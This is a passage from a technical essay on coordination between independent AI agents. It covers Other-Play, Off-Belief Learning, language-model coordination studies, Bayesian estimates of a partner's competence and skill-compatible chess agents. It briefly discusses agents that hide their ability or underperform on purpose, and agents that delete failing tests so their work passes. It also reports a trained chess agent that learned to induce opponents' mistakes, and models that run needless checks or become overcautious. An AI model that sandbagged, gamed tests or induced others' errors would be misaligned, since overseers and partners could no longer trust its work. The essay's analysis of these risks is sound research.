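In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, and this is the symmetry that Other-Play uses. Adding Other-Play to the self-play method raised the score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agent to predict which of its cards it could play raised the score to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They still lost all their lives in 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent.

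Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on a symmetry. One of its Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours leaves that rule unchanged, so training could not discourage it. In the 2021 tests, Other-Play agents tended to settle on number hints. They averaged about 22 points when paired with Other-Play agents from other training runs, but only 4 with an agent that preferred colour hints. A designer also has to list the symmetries in advance, which is easy for playing cards and much harder for a code repository.

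### Off-Belief Learning

The 2021 method, Off-Belief Learning, needs no list of symmetries. It separates two assumptions that self-play combines, one about what a partner's past actions meant and one about how the partner will act from now on.

Training starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks moves at random. The agent then learns a new policy, $\pi_1$, by valuing each situation as follows:

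$$V(h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h, \pi_0)\, V_1(s)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $s$ is one possible version of the game up to now, including hidden facts. $P(s \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability the agent would assign to $s$ if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far, and $V_1(s)$ is the score it would expect from $s$ if everyone followed $\pi_1$ from now on. The agent therefore interprets the past as if its partner had acted at random, but plans for a partner who will act sensibly.

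In Cat and Dog, suppose Bob sees the light come on. He treats Alice's action as random, and a random Alice would turn on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so he learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn zero on average, so he bails out for half a point. Alice can predict this, so she knows that signalling would earn them 0.5. Bailing out herself would earn 1, and removing the wall would earn 5, because Bob could then see the animal without having to interpret anything she did. In all ten runs of Off-Belief Learning, the agents learned to remove the wall, and agents from different runs also scored 5 when paired.

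Cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, show why the two assumptions should be separate. At the first level, the agent assumes that its partner will act at random in the future as well as in the past. Alice then has no reason to give up points for a clear view, because a Bob who acts at random would not use it, so she bails out for 1 point. She could have had 5 points by treating Bob as merely unfamiliar rather than incompetent.

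To train on larger games, Hu and colleagues first trained a separate network to estimate the hidden facts as if past moves had been random. At each step, the training program samples a possible situation from those estimates, simulates play up to the agent's next turn using the current policy, and scores the agent's move by the result. Because the assumption about past moves is fixed before training starts, a signal cannot gradually acquire a private meaning. Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one possible result for a given starting policy, so designers who independently use it with the same starting policy should end up with the same agent.

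The method can also be repeated, with each new level assuming that the previous level's trained agent made the past moves. If its partner passes up a move that looks useful, a level 2 agent infers that the partner probably knows something it doesn't. In Hanabi, level 1 agents, which use no conventions, scored 20.85 across training runs, and level 4 agents reached 23.76. When paired with a bot trained to imitate human players, level 4 agents averaged 16.76 and Other-Play agents averaged 8.55.

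Off-Belief Learning guarantees a single result only when players take turns. If two agents move at the same time in a one-step game, they have no past actions to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can put the moves into an artificial order, but the order may change the result, so independent designers would also have to agree on it. The method also needs a simulator that can replay imagined situations, which an agent working among strangers in a real repository does not have.

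Another limitation, which Hu and colleagues acknowledged, is that an agent that keeps treating the past as random will never pick up the conventions people often develop during a game. Later tests also showed that the method is far from able to cope with every stranger. A community-built Hanabi bot that follows a well-known set of human conventions scores about 21 with a copy of itself, but it averaged 5.19 with level 4 agents.

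### Language models in nine small games

Unlike trained game agents, language models have learned from a great deal of text about how people signal. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this helps in nine small games, including Cat and Dog. The prompts told each model that it would be paired with independent partners and should aim for a high score with them. Some models chose each move as they played, while others wrote a program for the whole game in a single answer.

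Several frontier models chose the gamble in Cat and Dog. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well when paired with copies of itself. But GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted "on" as naturally meaning dog. Gemini's written reasoning included the observation that nothing favoured one code over the other, but the model picked one anyway to avoid losing 5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were even worse signallers because they turned the light on for both animals, so even a partner who knew their code could not have learned which animal they had seen.

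Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe answer. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed out when they saw only a light. But Ministral-14B, which is about the same size as Qwen3-14B, signalled just as uselessly as Grok, so these results don't show that small models coordinate better. Results for newer models were also mixed. More time to reason made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

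Changes to the prompt also made the good choices less common. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall less often when Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light" or translated the rules into German. In another version, they told each model that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for either animal. It apparently relied on sharing a convention with its copy, although it had no such convention.

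The models' reading sometimes gave them two sensible answers. In a lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others (1.01 points instead of 1), while a big red arrow marked a different one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, and Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paid lever. Either is a reasonable meeting point, but two players who choose different levers earn nothing. Alphabetical order can also lead to a mismatch, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

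Hayler and colleagues' remedy was a coordination-friendly definition, a short statement of general principles that independent developers agree to give their agents. Their hand-written version tells the agent to reject a signal if a different, equally good signal could replace it, and to reject plans that depend on who takes which role when the two roles could be swapped. A second version, produced by an automated search, was about two-thirds shorter and begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations".

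The hand-written principles made a large difference in Cat and Dog. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged −0.75 points when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 had averaged 4.50. With the principles in the prompt, both scored 5 in every game, and pairs of different models also settled on removing the wall. Failures became less frequent in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped much less when models wrote whole programs in one answer.

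The principles also made agents too careful in some games. In a ten-round variant of Cat and Dog, partners can use the early rounds to establish a code and then earn nearly 10 points a round. Playing with a copy of itself, Grok averaged 95.8 points before it received the principles and 50 afterwards, because it gave up points for the safe option every time. In a game where a bridge collapses if both players stay on it, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each copy waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues still prefer this kind of error to a confident misunderstanding. That seems right for a single encounter in which mistakes do serious harm, but less convincing for agents that will share a repository for months.

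Sharing principles requires much less of agents than sharing a codebook. A repository's owner could put a few principles in the instructions for every agent, and human contributors could follow them too. The agents would still have to read the instructions and act on them.

### Programs that models write, test and revise

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, reached a far more favourable conclusion. Their newer models also wrote programs to play the games, but each model had up to two hours to improve its program by testing it with a copy. The researchers warned the models that the final program would play with independently written partners, and that a high score with a copy was useful only for finding faults. Each run began in a fresh workspace with a differently worded prompt. Once play began, the program ran without further help from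 the model.

Earlier methods had failed at two of the games. In Overcooked V2, partners prepare dishes but may not both know the recipe. In some kitchens an agent can give up 5 points to reveal the recipe, while a wrong delivery loses 20, so the choice resembles the one Alice faces. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, players have to remember hidden cards and learn from how their partner moves them. The table first gives scores for agents playing with copies of themselves, then for agents paired across separate runs of the same method. The Overcooked V2 scores are averages over six kitchens, and the Yokai scores are for nine cards with perfect memory.

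| Method | Overcooked V2 | Yokai | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 / −17 | 7.5 / 1.6 | 24.5 / 15.6 |
| Other-Play | 142 / 15 | 6.6 / 4.8 | – |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | – | 4.5 / 2.8 | 24.1 / 23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 / 66 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 13.8 / 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 / 159 | 4.9 / 4.7 | 21.9 / 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 / 156 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 20.0 / 19.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 / 170 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 19.7 / 19.4 |
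| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 / 176 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 20.6 / 19.5 |

The strongest models' programs scored nearly as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. In a harder version of Yokai, in which players can forget cards, Fable scored 6.9 across runs and Astra 6.5, compared with 5.7 for a small sample of human pairs. In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai tested, pairs of programs by different models also scored higher than the best earlier method did across its own runs.

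Memory of published solutions is unlikely to explain the whole result. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models about the games, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in which its programs had done well. The programs also coped with two kitchens that the researchers had just designed. General knowledge from training may still have helped independent runs reach similar solutions.

In Hanabi, the programs fell short of Off-Belief Learning when they played with programs from separate runs, but they did much better with the community bot. Without any instructions about conventions, Fable's programs averaged 14.87 with the bot, nearly three times the level 4 agents' score. After Fable read a description of the human conventions the bot follows, the average rose to 20.25, close to the bot's own score of about 21 with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues also trained a neural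 network by self-play while penalising it for departing from the moves of a program that followed the conventions. With Astra's programs as the guide, this hybrid scored 24.14 across runs and 21.97 with the bot.

### What separates the two results

Chirra and colleagues changed both the models and the procedure, so they ran a comparison to separate the two effects. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra write programs for ten game settings, once in a single answer and once with repeated testing and revision.

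The choice of model alone made a large difference. In the simplest Overcooked V2 kitchen, single-answer programs scored 56 across runs for Luna, 88 for Sol and 151 for Astra. Astra's single answers beat the best earlier method in nine of the ten settings, although the results for the models in Hayler and colleagues' study gave little reason to expect this. Revision raised the scores in that kitchen to 85, 174 and 191, and improved on the single answer in 25 of the 30 comparisons across all three models and ten settings.

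Revision is also risky, because the only partner available for testing is a copy. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with copies, the more capable models scored higher but lost more when paired with programs from other runs, because they were better at inventing private codes. They were also better at avoiding such codes when told to work with strangers, so the outcome depends on the instruction as well as the model.

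The two studies are compatible given these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both, often gambled when asked for a single move in Cat and Dog, but wrote programs that worked well with strangers when it had two hours to test them. An agent in a repository is usually closer to the single-move case. It can run its own code repeatedly, but it has no simulator of the other contributors and mostly has to decide on the spot how to tell them something.

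In a smaller experiment, *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) found that three models from different makers understood one another's signals less reliably than signals from their own copies. Coordination that works between copies may therefore not work between models from different makers. The test used only 30 word pairs, all chosen because every model had succeeded on them with its own copy, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

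### Unfamiliar partners and weak partners

Most of these experiments pair strong agents with strong agents, or an agent with another run of the same method, so they measure the effect of unfamiliarity much more than that of unequal ability. The Hanabi scores show how different the two problems are. Self-play agents score 24.5 points with copies of themselves but 15.6 with agents from other training runs, because they fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Luna's programs drop only from 13.8 to 13.2, so their low scores come mostly from weak play.

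Shared conventions may widen a gap in ability. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models the written Hanabi conventions, Astra's score across runs rose from 19.4 to 21.1, while Luna's fell from 13.2 to 0.9. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 15.6 to 10.5 with its own other runs but rose from 6.0 to 12.8 with the bot. Models also found it easier to recall the conventions than to use them. Four leading models earned between 83% and 89% of the marks for recall, but only 42% to 75% for applying the conventions to worked examples. A repository owner who responds to every misunderstanding by adding rules could make the cheap agent less useful.

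Removing the wall in Cat and Dog protects Alice from a Bob who uses a different code, but it still relies on him to recognise the animal. If he always guesses and is right with probability $r$, removing the wall earns a net $20r - 15$ points on average, which beats bailing out for 1 point only if $r$ is above 80%. With a Bob who misnames one animal in four, removing the wall earns nothing on average, and Alice would do better to bail out. She cannot find out how often he is wrong in a game with only one round.

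## Estimating another agent's competence from its behaviour

Agents that share a repository for weeks can learn far more about each other than Alice and Bob can in one round, because each finished task is evidence about the agent that did it. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork usually define a few partner types, which are hypotheses about how another agent behaves, and use such evidence to work out which type fits the partner best.

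### Partner types and Bayes' rule

Each type on the list gives a probability to everything the partner might do in a given situation. The agent also needs a prior for each type, which is the probability that the partner is of that type before it has done anything. After each action the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid H) = \frac{P(\theta)\,L(H \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,L(H \mid \theta')}$$

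Here $\theta$ is a type, $H$ is the partner's record so far, $P(\theta)$ is the prior, and $L(H \mid \theta)$ is the probability of that record if the partner is of type $\theta$. The agent then chooses the action with the best average result, weighting each type by its current probability.

Suppose the agent repairing the payments library considers two types for the agent that writes tests. A competent type makes an error in 5% of tasks and a weak type in 30%, and the priors are even. The test-writer then completes five tasks and gets one wrong. A weak agent would produce that record with probability $0.3 \times 0.7^4 = 0.072$ and a competent one with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^4 = 0.041$, so

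$$P(\text{weak}) = \frac{0.072}{0.072 + 0.041} \approx 0.64$$

The chance of an error in the next task is $0.64 \times 0.30 + 0.36 \times 0.05$, or about 21%.

Errors are much stronger evidence than successes in this example. Each error multiplies the odds that the partner is weak by 6 (0.30 divided by 0.05), while each success multiplies them by only about 0.74, so it takes almost six successes to cancel one error. Two errors in the first two tasks would make the agent 97% sure that its partner is weak. The agent would need ten successes in a row to be 95% sure that its partner is competent.

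The prior matters a lot when the record is short. If the agent had started by estimating a 10% chance that its partner was weak, perhaps because the partner runs on a model with a good reputation, the same five tasks would have raised that estimate to only 16%.

### When checking is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance of an error, $q$ the chance that a check catches it, $L$ the loss from an error that gets through and $c$ the cost of checking. If only the current task matters, a check is worth making when

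$$q\,p\,L > c$$

If a test takes 20 minutes to review and a missed error takes two hours to fix, a 21% chance of error means that skipping the review loses 25 minutes on average. A review that catches every error is therefore worthwhile, but one that catches three errors in four saves only 19 minutes on average, less than the time it takes. If reviews are perfect and the next three find no errors, the expected loss from skipping a review falls to about 18 minutes, and the agent can stop reviewing.

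The agent should average over the types, because acting only on the most likely one can be a serious mistake. Suppose a good record has lowered the chance that the partner is weak to 20%, and a missed error now takes five hours to fix. An agent that assumed its partner was competent would skip the review, expecting to lose 15 minutes by doing so. Averaging over both types gives an expected loss of 30 minutes.

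A check can also save time on later tasks, because the agent learns from it how to treat its partner. Suppose again that errors take two hours to fix and the chance of a weak partner is 20%, and that missed errors come to light only after the job is over. Skipping a review loses 12 minutes on average, so a 20-minute review takes 8 minutes more than it saves on the current task. But the review has a 10% chance of finding an error, which would raise the chance of a weak partner to 60%. Reviewing all later work would then save 4 minutes per task. On average, the first review saves 0.4 minutes per later task, so it takes about 20 later tasks to break even.

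### PLASTIC and Harsanyi-Bellman coordination

Much of the early work on types used simple games. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) presented PLASTIC, an algorithm that applies what an agent knows about past teammates to new ones. One test was a pursuit game in which four predators try to trap a prey on a grid. PLASTIC controlled one predator and had four hand-written types to choose from. Its teammates came from students' coursework, and none of the types described them correctly. A wrong type can evidently still be useful if it is close enough, since the teams caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 moves, compared with 9.97 when the fourth predator behaved like the students' own.

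*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) introduced Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, which combines beliefs about types with planning for long-term reward. In the paper's foraging game, players have different ability levels, and those beside a piece of food can lift it only if their combined level is high enough. Some partners changed their behaviour at random, and the agent's types again matched none of them exactly. The agent was still more than twice as efficient as three learning algorithms that used no types, and more than three times as efficient when it gave recent behaviour extra weight. However, the researchers told the agent every player's level, so it had to work out only its partners' strategies.

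Both teams also modified Bayes' rule so that a single action to which a type assigned zero probability does not permanently eliminate that type. PLASTIC multiplies a type's weight by $1 - \eta(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the type assigned to the observed action and $\eta$ is at most 0.5, so one action can remove at most half the weight. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add the probabilities of past actions instead of multiplying them.

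These rules are better for identifying a partner's strategy than for estimating its error rate. Applied to the test-writer with $\eta = 0.5$, PLASTIC's rule puts the chance of a weak partner at 42% after one error in five tasks, where Bayes' rule gives 64%. A partner that went on failing 30% of its tasks would eventually look competent, because the rule favours whichever type gives the usual outcome a higher probability. Both types usually succeed, so the rule favours the competent one. Adding probabilities has the same flaw. An agent judging reliability should keep Bayes' rule and avoid types that give any action zero probability.

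Another common simplification is to treat partners' types as independent, as Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy note in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015). This assumption is doubtful in a repository where two agents may run on the same model. If they do, an error by one is some evidence about the other.

### Learned models of partners

Researchers cannot write down types for every unfamiliar agent, so they began to learn them from data. Barrett and colleagues used PLASTIC to model 28 past student teams, each from 50,000 observed moves. With this data, PLASTIC could build a useful model of a new team from as few as ten moves by that team.

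PLASTIC works only when the agent can see its teammates' actions, which is often impossible. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *RecBayes* by using a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained it on records of the agent's own actions and its limited view of the grid, each labelled with the team and task it came from. In use, the network gives a probability for every known combination of team and task, and the agent weights the policies it has learned for those combinations accordingly. The network replaces the hand-built tables that earlier Bayesian methods needed, and the approach worked on grids with almost a million possible states.

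Ribeiro and colleagues scored RecBayes on a scale from 0 for random moves to 1 for a regular team member, and counted anything above 0.90 as near-optimal. One version reached that level in 10 of 12 settings and the other in 11. But the scale is rather generous. In one setting the agent took 21 steps to finish a task that a regular member finished in under 10, and still scored 0.95 because random moves took 271. RecBayes also cannot recognise teams or tasks it was not trained on.

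Teams can also change in size, which is a problem for a network that expects a fixed number of inputs. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by labelling each piece of behaviour with the agent it came from, so the same network can read records of larger or smaller groups. The system retrieves similar past behaviour by teammates and opponents and uses it to adjust the agent's policy. The paper reports better results than established methods with unfamiliar partners in three sets of games.

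### Skill as noise, style as a goal

A network that recognises a team does not necessarily show how good its members are. A common way to measure skill directly is to assume that the partner tends to choose good actions but does so with some noise:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

$Q(a)$ measures how good action $a$ is for the partner's goal, and $\beta$ measures the partner's skill. A partner with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very high $\beta$ almost always chooses the best action.

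When one of two actions is a point better than the other, a partner with a $\beta$ of 2.94 picks the worse action 5% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.85 picks it 30% of the time. These are the error rates of the competent and weak types above. If the gap grows to two points, the rates fall to 0.3% and 15%. Unlike a plain error rate, the model therefore predicts that partners make large mistakes less often than small ones. It handles systematic mistakes badly. For example, an agent that reads (row, column) as (column, row) is wrong whenever the two numbers differ, however much depends on the answer.

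Driving researchers have used similar mathematics to estimate what a driver wants. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, borrowed social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how much weight people give to others' interests. They expressed it as an angle $\varphi$:

$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{other}}\sin\varphi$$

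$U$ is what the driver tries to maximise, and the two $r$ terms are the rewards to the driver and to the other road user. At 0° the driver is purely selfish, and at 45° both rewards count equally. If letting a car merge delays a driver by one second and saves the other car three, the driver gives way at any angle above about 18°. The automated car estimates the angle that best explains how a driver is moving and uses it to predict what the driver will do next. On recorded motorway traffic, this reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%.

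The noise model assumes the partner's goal is known and attributes every bad choice to a lack of skill, whereas social value orientation assumes reasonable skill and attributes the same choice to the driver's priorities. Social value orientation may therefore classify a driver who never noticed the merging car as selfish.

### Weak ability or a different goal

More data does not always show which explanation of an agent's behaviour is right. An agent that is bad at writing tests might delete a useful test in 30% of its tasks. A skilled agent might do so equally often because its user sometimes demands that every test pass. If the agent judging them sees only how often they delete useful tests, it cannot tell them apart, even after a thousand tasks.

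An agent whose partner deletes tests can judge whether the partner is weak or has a different goal by looking at when the deletions happen. A weak partner should make more mistakes on difficult code, and some of them will hurt its own user. A partner with a different goal will delete failing tests and leave passing ones, even where the code is simple. Giving the partner an easy task with no deadline is therefore more informative than watching it do more of the same work. Asking why it deleted a test is easier, although the answer may not be reliable.

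In the 2026 study of agents with different goals, Taylor-Davies and colleagues showed that it can be hard to act on such a difference. In one game, two players earned a full point by meeting in a corner that both of them valued, or 0.2 points by going to the centre alone. When the players valued different corners, every trained agent sometimes went to a corner anyway and waited for a partner who had no reason to come. A standard learning algorithm chose the centre less than 30% of the time.

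Taylor-Davies and colleagues also trained one of their agents to predict its partner's next action, and tested it in a foraging game where each partner displayed a cue to its goals. Prediction raised the agent's score by 5.5% when the cue was clear, 95% when it was very noisy and 143% when there was no cue. Behaviour can evidently reveal goals when nothing else does. But both players had the same ability throughout, so the study does not show whether an agent could distinguish a partner with a different goal from one that was trying to help but failing.

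### Varying ability, changing partners and short records

A single estimate of competence is also misleading when an agent's ability varies by task, as it does for language-model agents. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate profile for each agent in each field. If an agent regularly states 90% confidence but reasons unevenly, the system discounts its later claims in that field without changing its other profiles. But each profile needs its own evidence. If it takes ten successes in a row to be 95% sure of a partner in one kind of work, it takes fifty to be that sure in each of five kinds.

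A partner may also improve, or suddenly switch to a cheaper model. An agent can allow for this by discounting old evidence, but this limits how confident it can become. An agent that started from even priors and counted only the last five tasks could not be more than 82% sure that its partner was competent, however long the partner's record of success.

Partners that hide their ability are harder to deal with. An agent might do small tasks perfectly until somebody trusts it with a large one, or do tedious work badly so that others take it over. In the worked example, ten flawless small tasks bring the chance that the partner is weak below 5%, but they are little evidence of how it will perform on a task where it has something to gain by failing. The list of types can include a deceptive one, but if that type behaves exactly like a competent partner until the large task arrives, the agent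 cannot use the record to tell them apart and has to rely on limiting what its partner can damage.

In a one-off meeting, the agent has to rely almost entirely on its prior. Even five tasks provide little evidence, since a weak agent completes all five without an error about 17% of the time, and a competent one makes at least one error about 23% of the time.

### How well language models judge each other

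Language models can often identify the most reliable of several partners from their records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models the history of four peers and asked them to pick the best one. Most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, frontier models stayed above 85%, but two small Qwen models scored between 40% and 52.5%, where guessing would score 25%. An agent that runs on a small model may therefore be bad at judging its partners as well as at its own tasks.

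Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested whether models act on such judgements. Four agents had to assemble a password from the answers to four puzzles, and each knew only its own. Checking a partner's puzzle cost a coin, and submitting a wrong password was fatal. Chen scripted one partner's answers and compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. With a partner that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 a game to 1.3, and three other leading models did much the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash only cut its checks from 6.2 to 5.7. Its agents mostly died because nobody submitted a password in time.

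After the partner made an error, the models took longer to trust it again than they had taken to trust a partner with a clean record. That may be rational, because it takes many successes to cancel one error. Their reaction to the timing of errors is harder to justify. When an agent made two errors in consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at that agent, but only 24% when the errors came four games apart. Chen points out that the spread-out errors should have caused at least as much suspicion, because there were just as many and they were more recent. The puzzles were simple arithmetic and each condition had at most ten runs, so differences between models are uncertain.

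*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) compared the choices of seven newer models with the mathematically best ones in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check or help a partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%. The prompts stated how often partners fail and how they might change, so the models did not have to come up with possible partner types themselves, as an agent in a real repository would.

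Unnecessary testing was the most common problem. In 32 scenarios the best opening move was not to test the partner, yet Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of all the unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision. In another scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046.

Some models that bought too many tests also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, or rely on one adviser and find out whether that adviser was right. Reserving both cost slightly less at first but more over three rounds, because the agent learned only that at least one route had worked. Across 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet 5 made the better long-term choice once and Sol made it every time. When Chu and Huang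 offered similar information as an explicit audit in seven matched cases, Sonnet 5 bought it every time.

Better estimates alone may not fix this. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule implies about the partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones. Other experiments have also found that agents fail to act on what they know. Teams identified their expert but ignored the expert's advice, and negotiators read the other side correctly but didn't use that knowledge when bargaining.

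## Acting alongside a weaker partner

The best move for a strong agent working alone can be the wrong one when it has a weak partner. Suppose the agent repairing the payments library has good evidence that the test-writer is weak. It can fix the bug with a two-line patch, or reorganise the whole module so that this kind of bug cannot come back. The reorganisation is better engineering. But the test-writer has to write tests for the changed code, and it may be able to do that for the patch and not for the reorganised module.

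The clearest evidence comes from chess. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build players that are skill-compatible, meaning they get good joint results with a much weaker partner.

### Two kinds of team chess

The strong player in these experiments was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, set to play at a rating of about 3050, beyond any human. The weak player was a version of Maia, a family of programs each trained on tens of millions of online games by players at one level. Each program plays the move a person at that level would probably make and does not look ahead. Most of the experiments used the weakest version, which imitates players rated 1100, at roughly the 20th percentile of the website Lichess.

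In the tag-team game, each side has a strong player and a Maia. A coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it, and they cannot consult. In the other game, hand and brain, the strong player is the brain and names a kind of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the hand and decides which knight to move and where. Grandmasters also play this variant, and Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

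A made-up position shows why he might. Suppose a sharp move gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the strong player makes its next move, but only 40% if Maia does. For a quieter move, the chances are 80% and 70%. If $q$ is the chance that Maia moves next, each option is worth

$$(1-q)\,V_{\text{strong}} + q\,V_{\text{weak}}$$

where the two $V$ terms are the chances of winning with each player. With a fair coin, the sharp move is worth 65% and the quiet one 75%. The sharp move is better only if Maia moves next less than a quarter of the time. Leela would choose it anyway, because it plans as though it will make every move itself.

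### Three ways to build a compatible player

Hamade and colleagues' first design adds search to Maia. It explores the continuations to which Maia assigns a high probability and scores them with Maia's own evaluation, so it doesn't need a strong engine.

The second design calculates expected outcomes. In the tag-team game, it takes five promising moves and simulates the two turns after each one, for all four combinations of strong and weak players who might take those turns. It then picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each kind of piece. The design takes a lot of computing, and the tag-team version needs a model of all three other players.

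The third design starts as Leela and trains further on 10,000 games between teams that each pair Leela with Maia.

Each new player then teamed up with a Maia against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. The table gives the percentage of points won, with a draw counting as half a point. The last column shows how the tag-team versions did in ordinary chess against Leela.

| Stronger player on the team | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
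|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with Maia | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected outcomes | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Trained with the partner | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three designs beat Leela's team in both games, although Leela easily beats them one to one. A second Maia in the stronger partner's place did very badly (bottom row), which rules out the idea that Leela was simply too strong to work well with Maia.

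Each move by the expected-outcomes player reduced its winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weaker partner, Maia, lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 when partnered with Leela. Maia's improvement was about four times as large as the stronger player's extra loss.

### Helping a partner and tripping an opponent

Part of the difference between the two Maias arose because the expected-outcomes player helped its own Maia, leaving positions in which it made smaller mistakes. The player also left positions in which the opposing Maia made bigger mistakes. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more per move after the expected-outcomes player moved than after that player's own Maia moved.

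Hamade and colleagues tested the two effects separately with one version that only looked for traps and another that only looked for ways to help. The trapper scored 62.5% and the helper 57%, so giving up traps cut the full version's lead by more than half. They suspect that trapping is easier because the opponent's mistake comes on the next move, whereas help must still work after an opponent has replied.

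In chess, nobody minds if a player makes a weaker opponent blunder, because both agreed to play and the blunder loses only a game. Outside chess, the weaker agent may be a learner driver at a junction or a cheap model buying something for its owner, and making it err might lead to a crash or a bad contract.

The player trained with its partner is the most worrying of the three in this respect because nobody programmed it to set traps. It learned from games in which its team was trying to win, and it came to induce mistakes by the opposing Maia while giving its own Maia no more immediate help than Leela did. A company that trains an agent to get good results alongside weak colleagues, in a market with weak competitors, could easily get the same behaviour without noticing, because the team's score doesn't show whether the agent helped its colleagues or caused its competitors to make mistakes.

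### Knowing how a partner is weak

These players also depend on a fairly accurate picture of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the 1100-rated Maias with 1900-rated ones, three of the six players designed for the weaker version lost to Leela's team, while all six designed for the stronger version still won with the weaker one. Overestimating the others was safer here, probably because a trap meant for a weaker player is a bad move against a 1900-rated player who sees through it. That explanation depends on there being opponents, so the result may not hold in settings without them.

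Rough models of individual partners worked reasonably well. When paired with programs that imitate 23 Lichess players, an expected-outcomes player that used the nearest generic Maia as its model of each partner scored a median of 53.3% and clearly won in 18 of the 23 cases.

Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it was about as strong as the 1100-rated Maia. With this partner, the expected-outcomes player designed for Maia scored only 44%, while one designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. So the stronger agent needs some idea of which errors its partner makes, as well as how often it makes them. It may need to treat two cheap language models quite differently even if they have the same test scores.

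Better models of human players are now available. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the separate Maias with one model that covers the whole range of skill. *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search* presents Allie, which learned from human games. Against online players rated 1000 to 2600, Allie came within 49 rating points of their level on average. That makes for an even game, but playing at a partner's level is a poor way to help it, as the second Maia's 7.5% shows. Hamade and colleagues tested their players only with other programs, so it is still unclear how well they would work with people.

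### The cooking games

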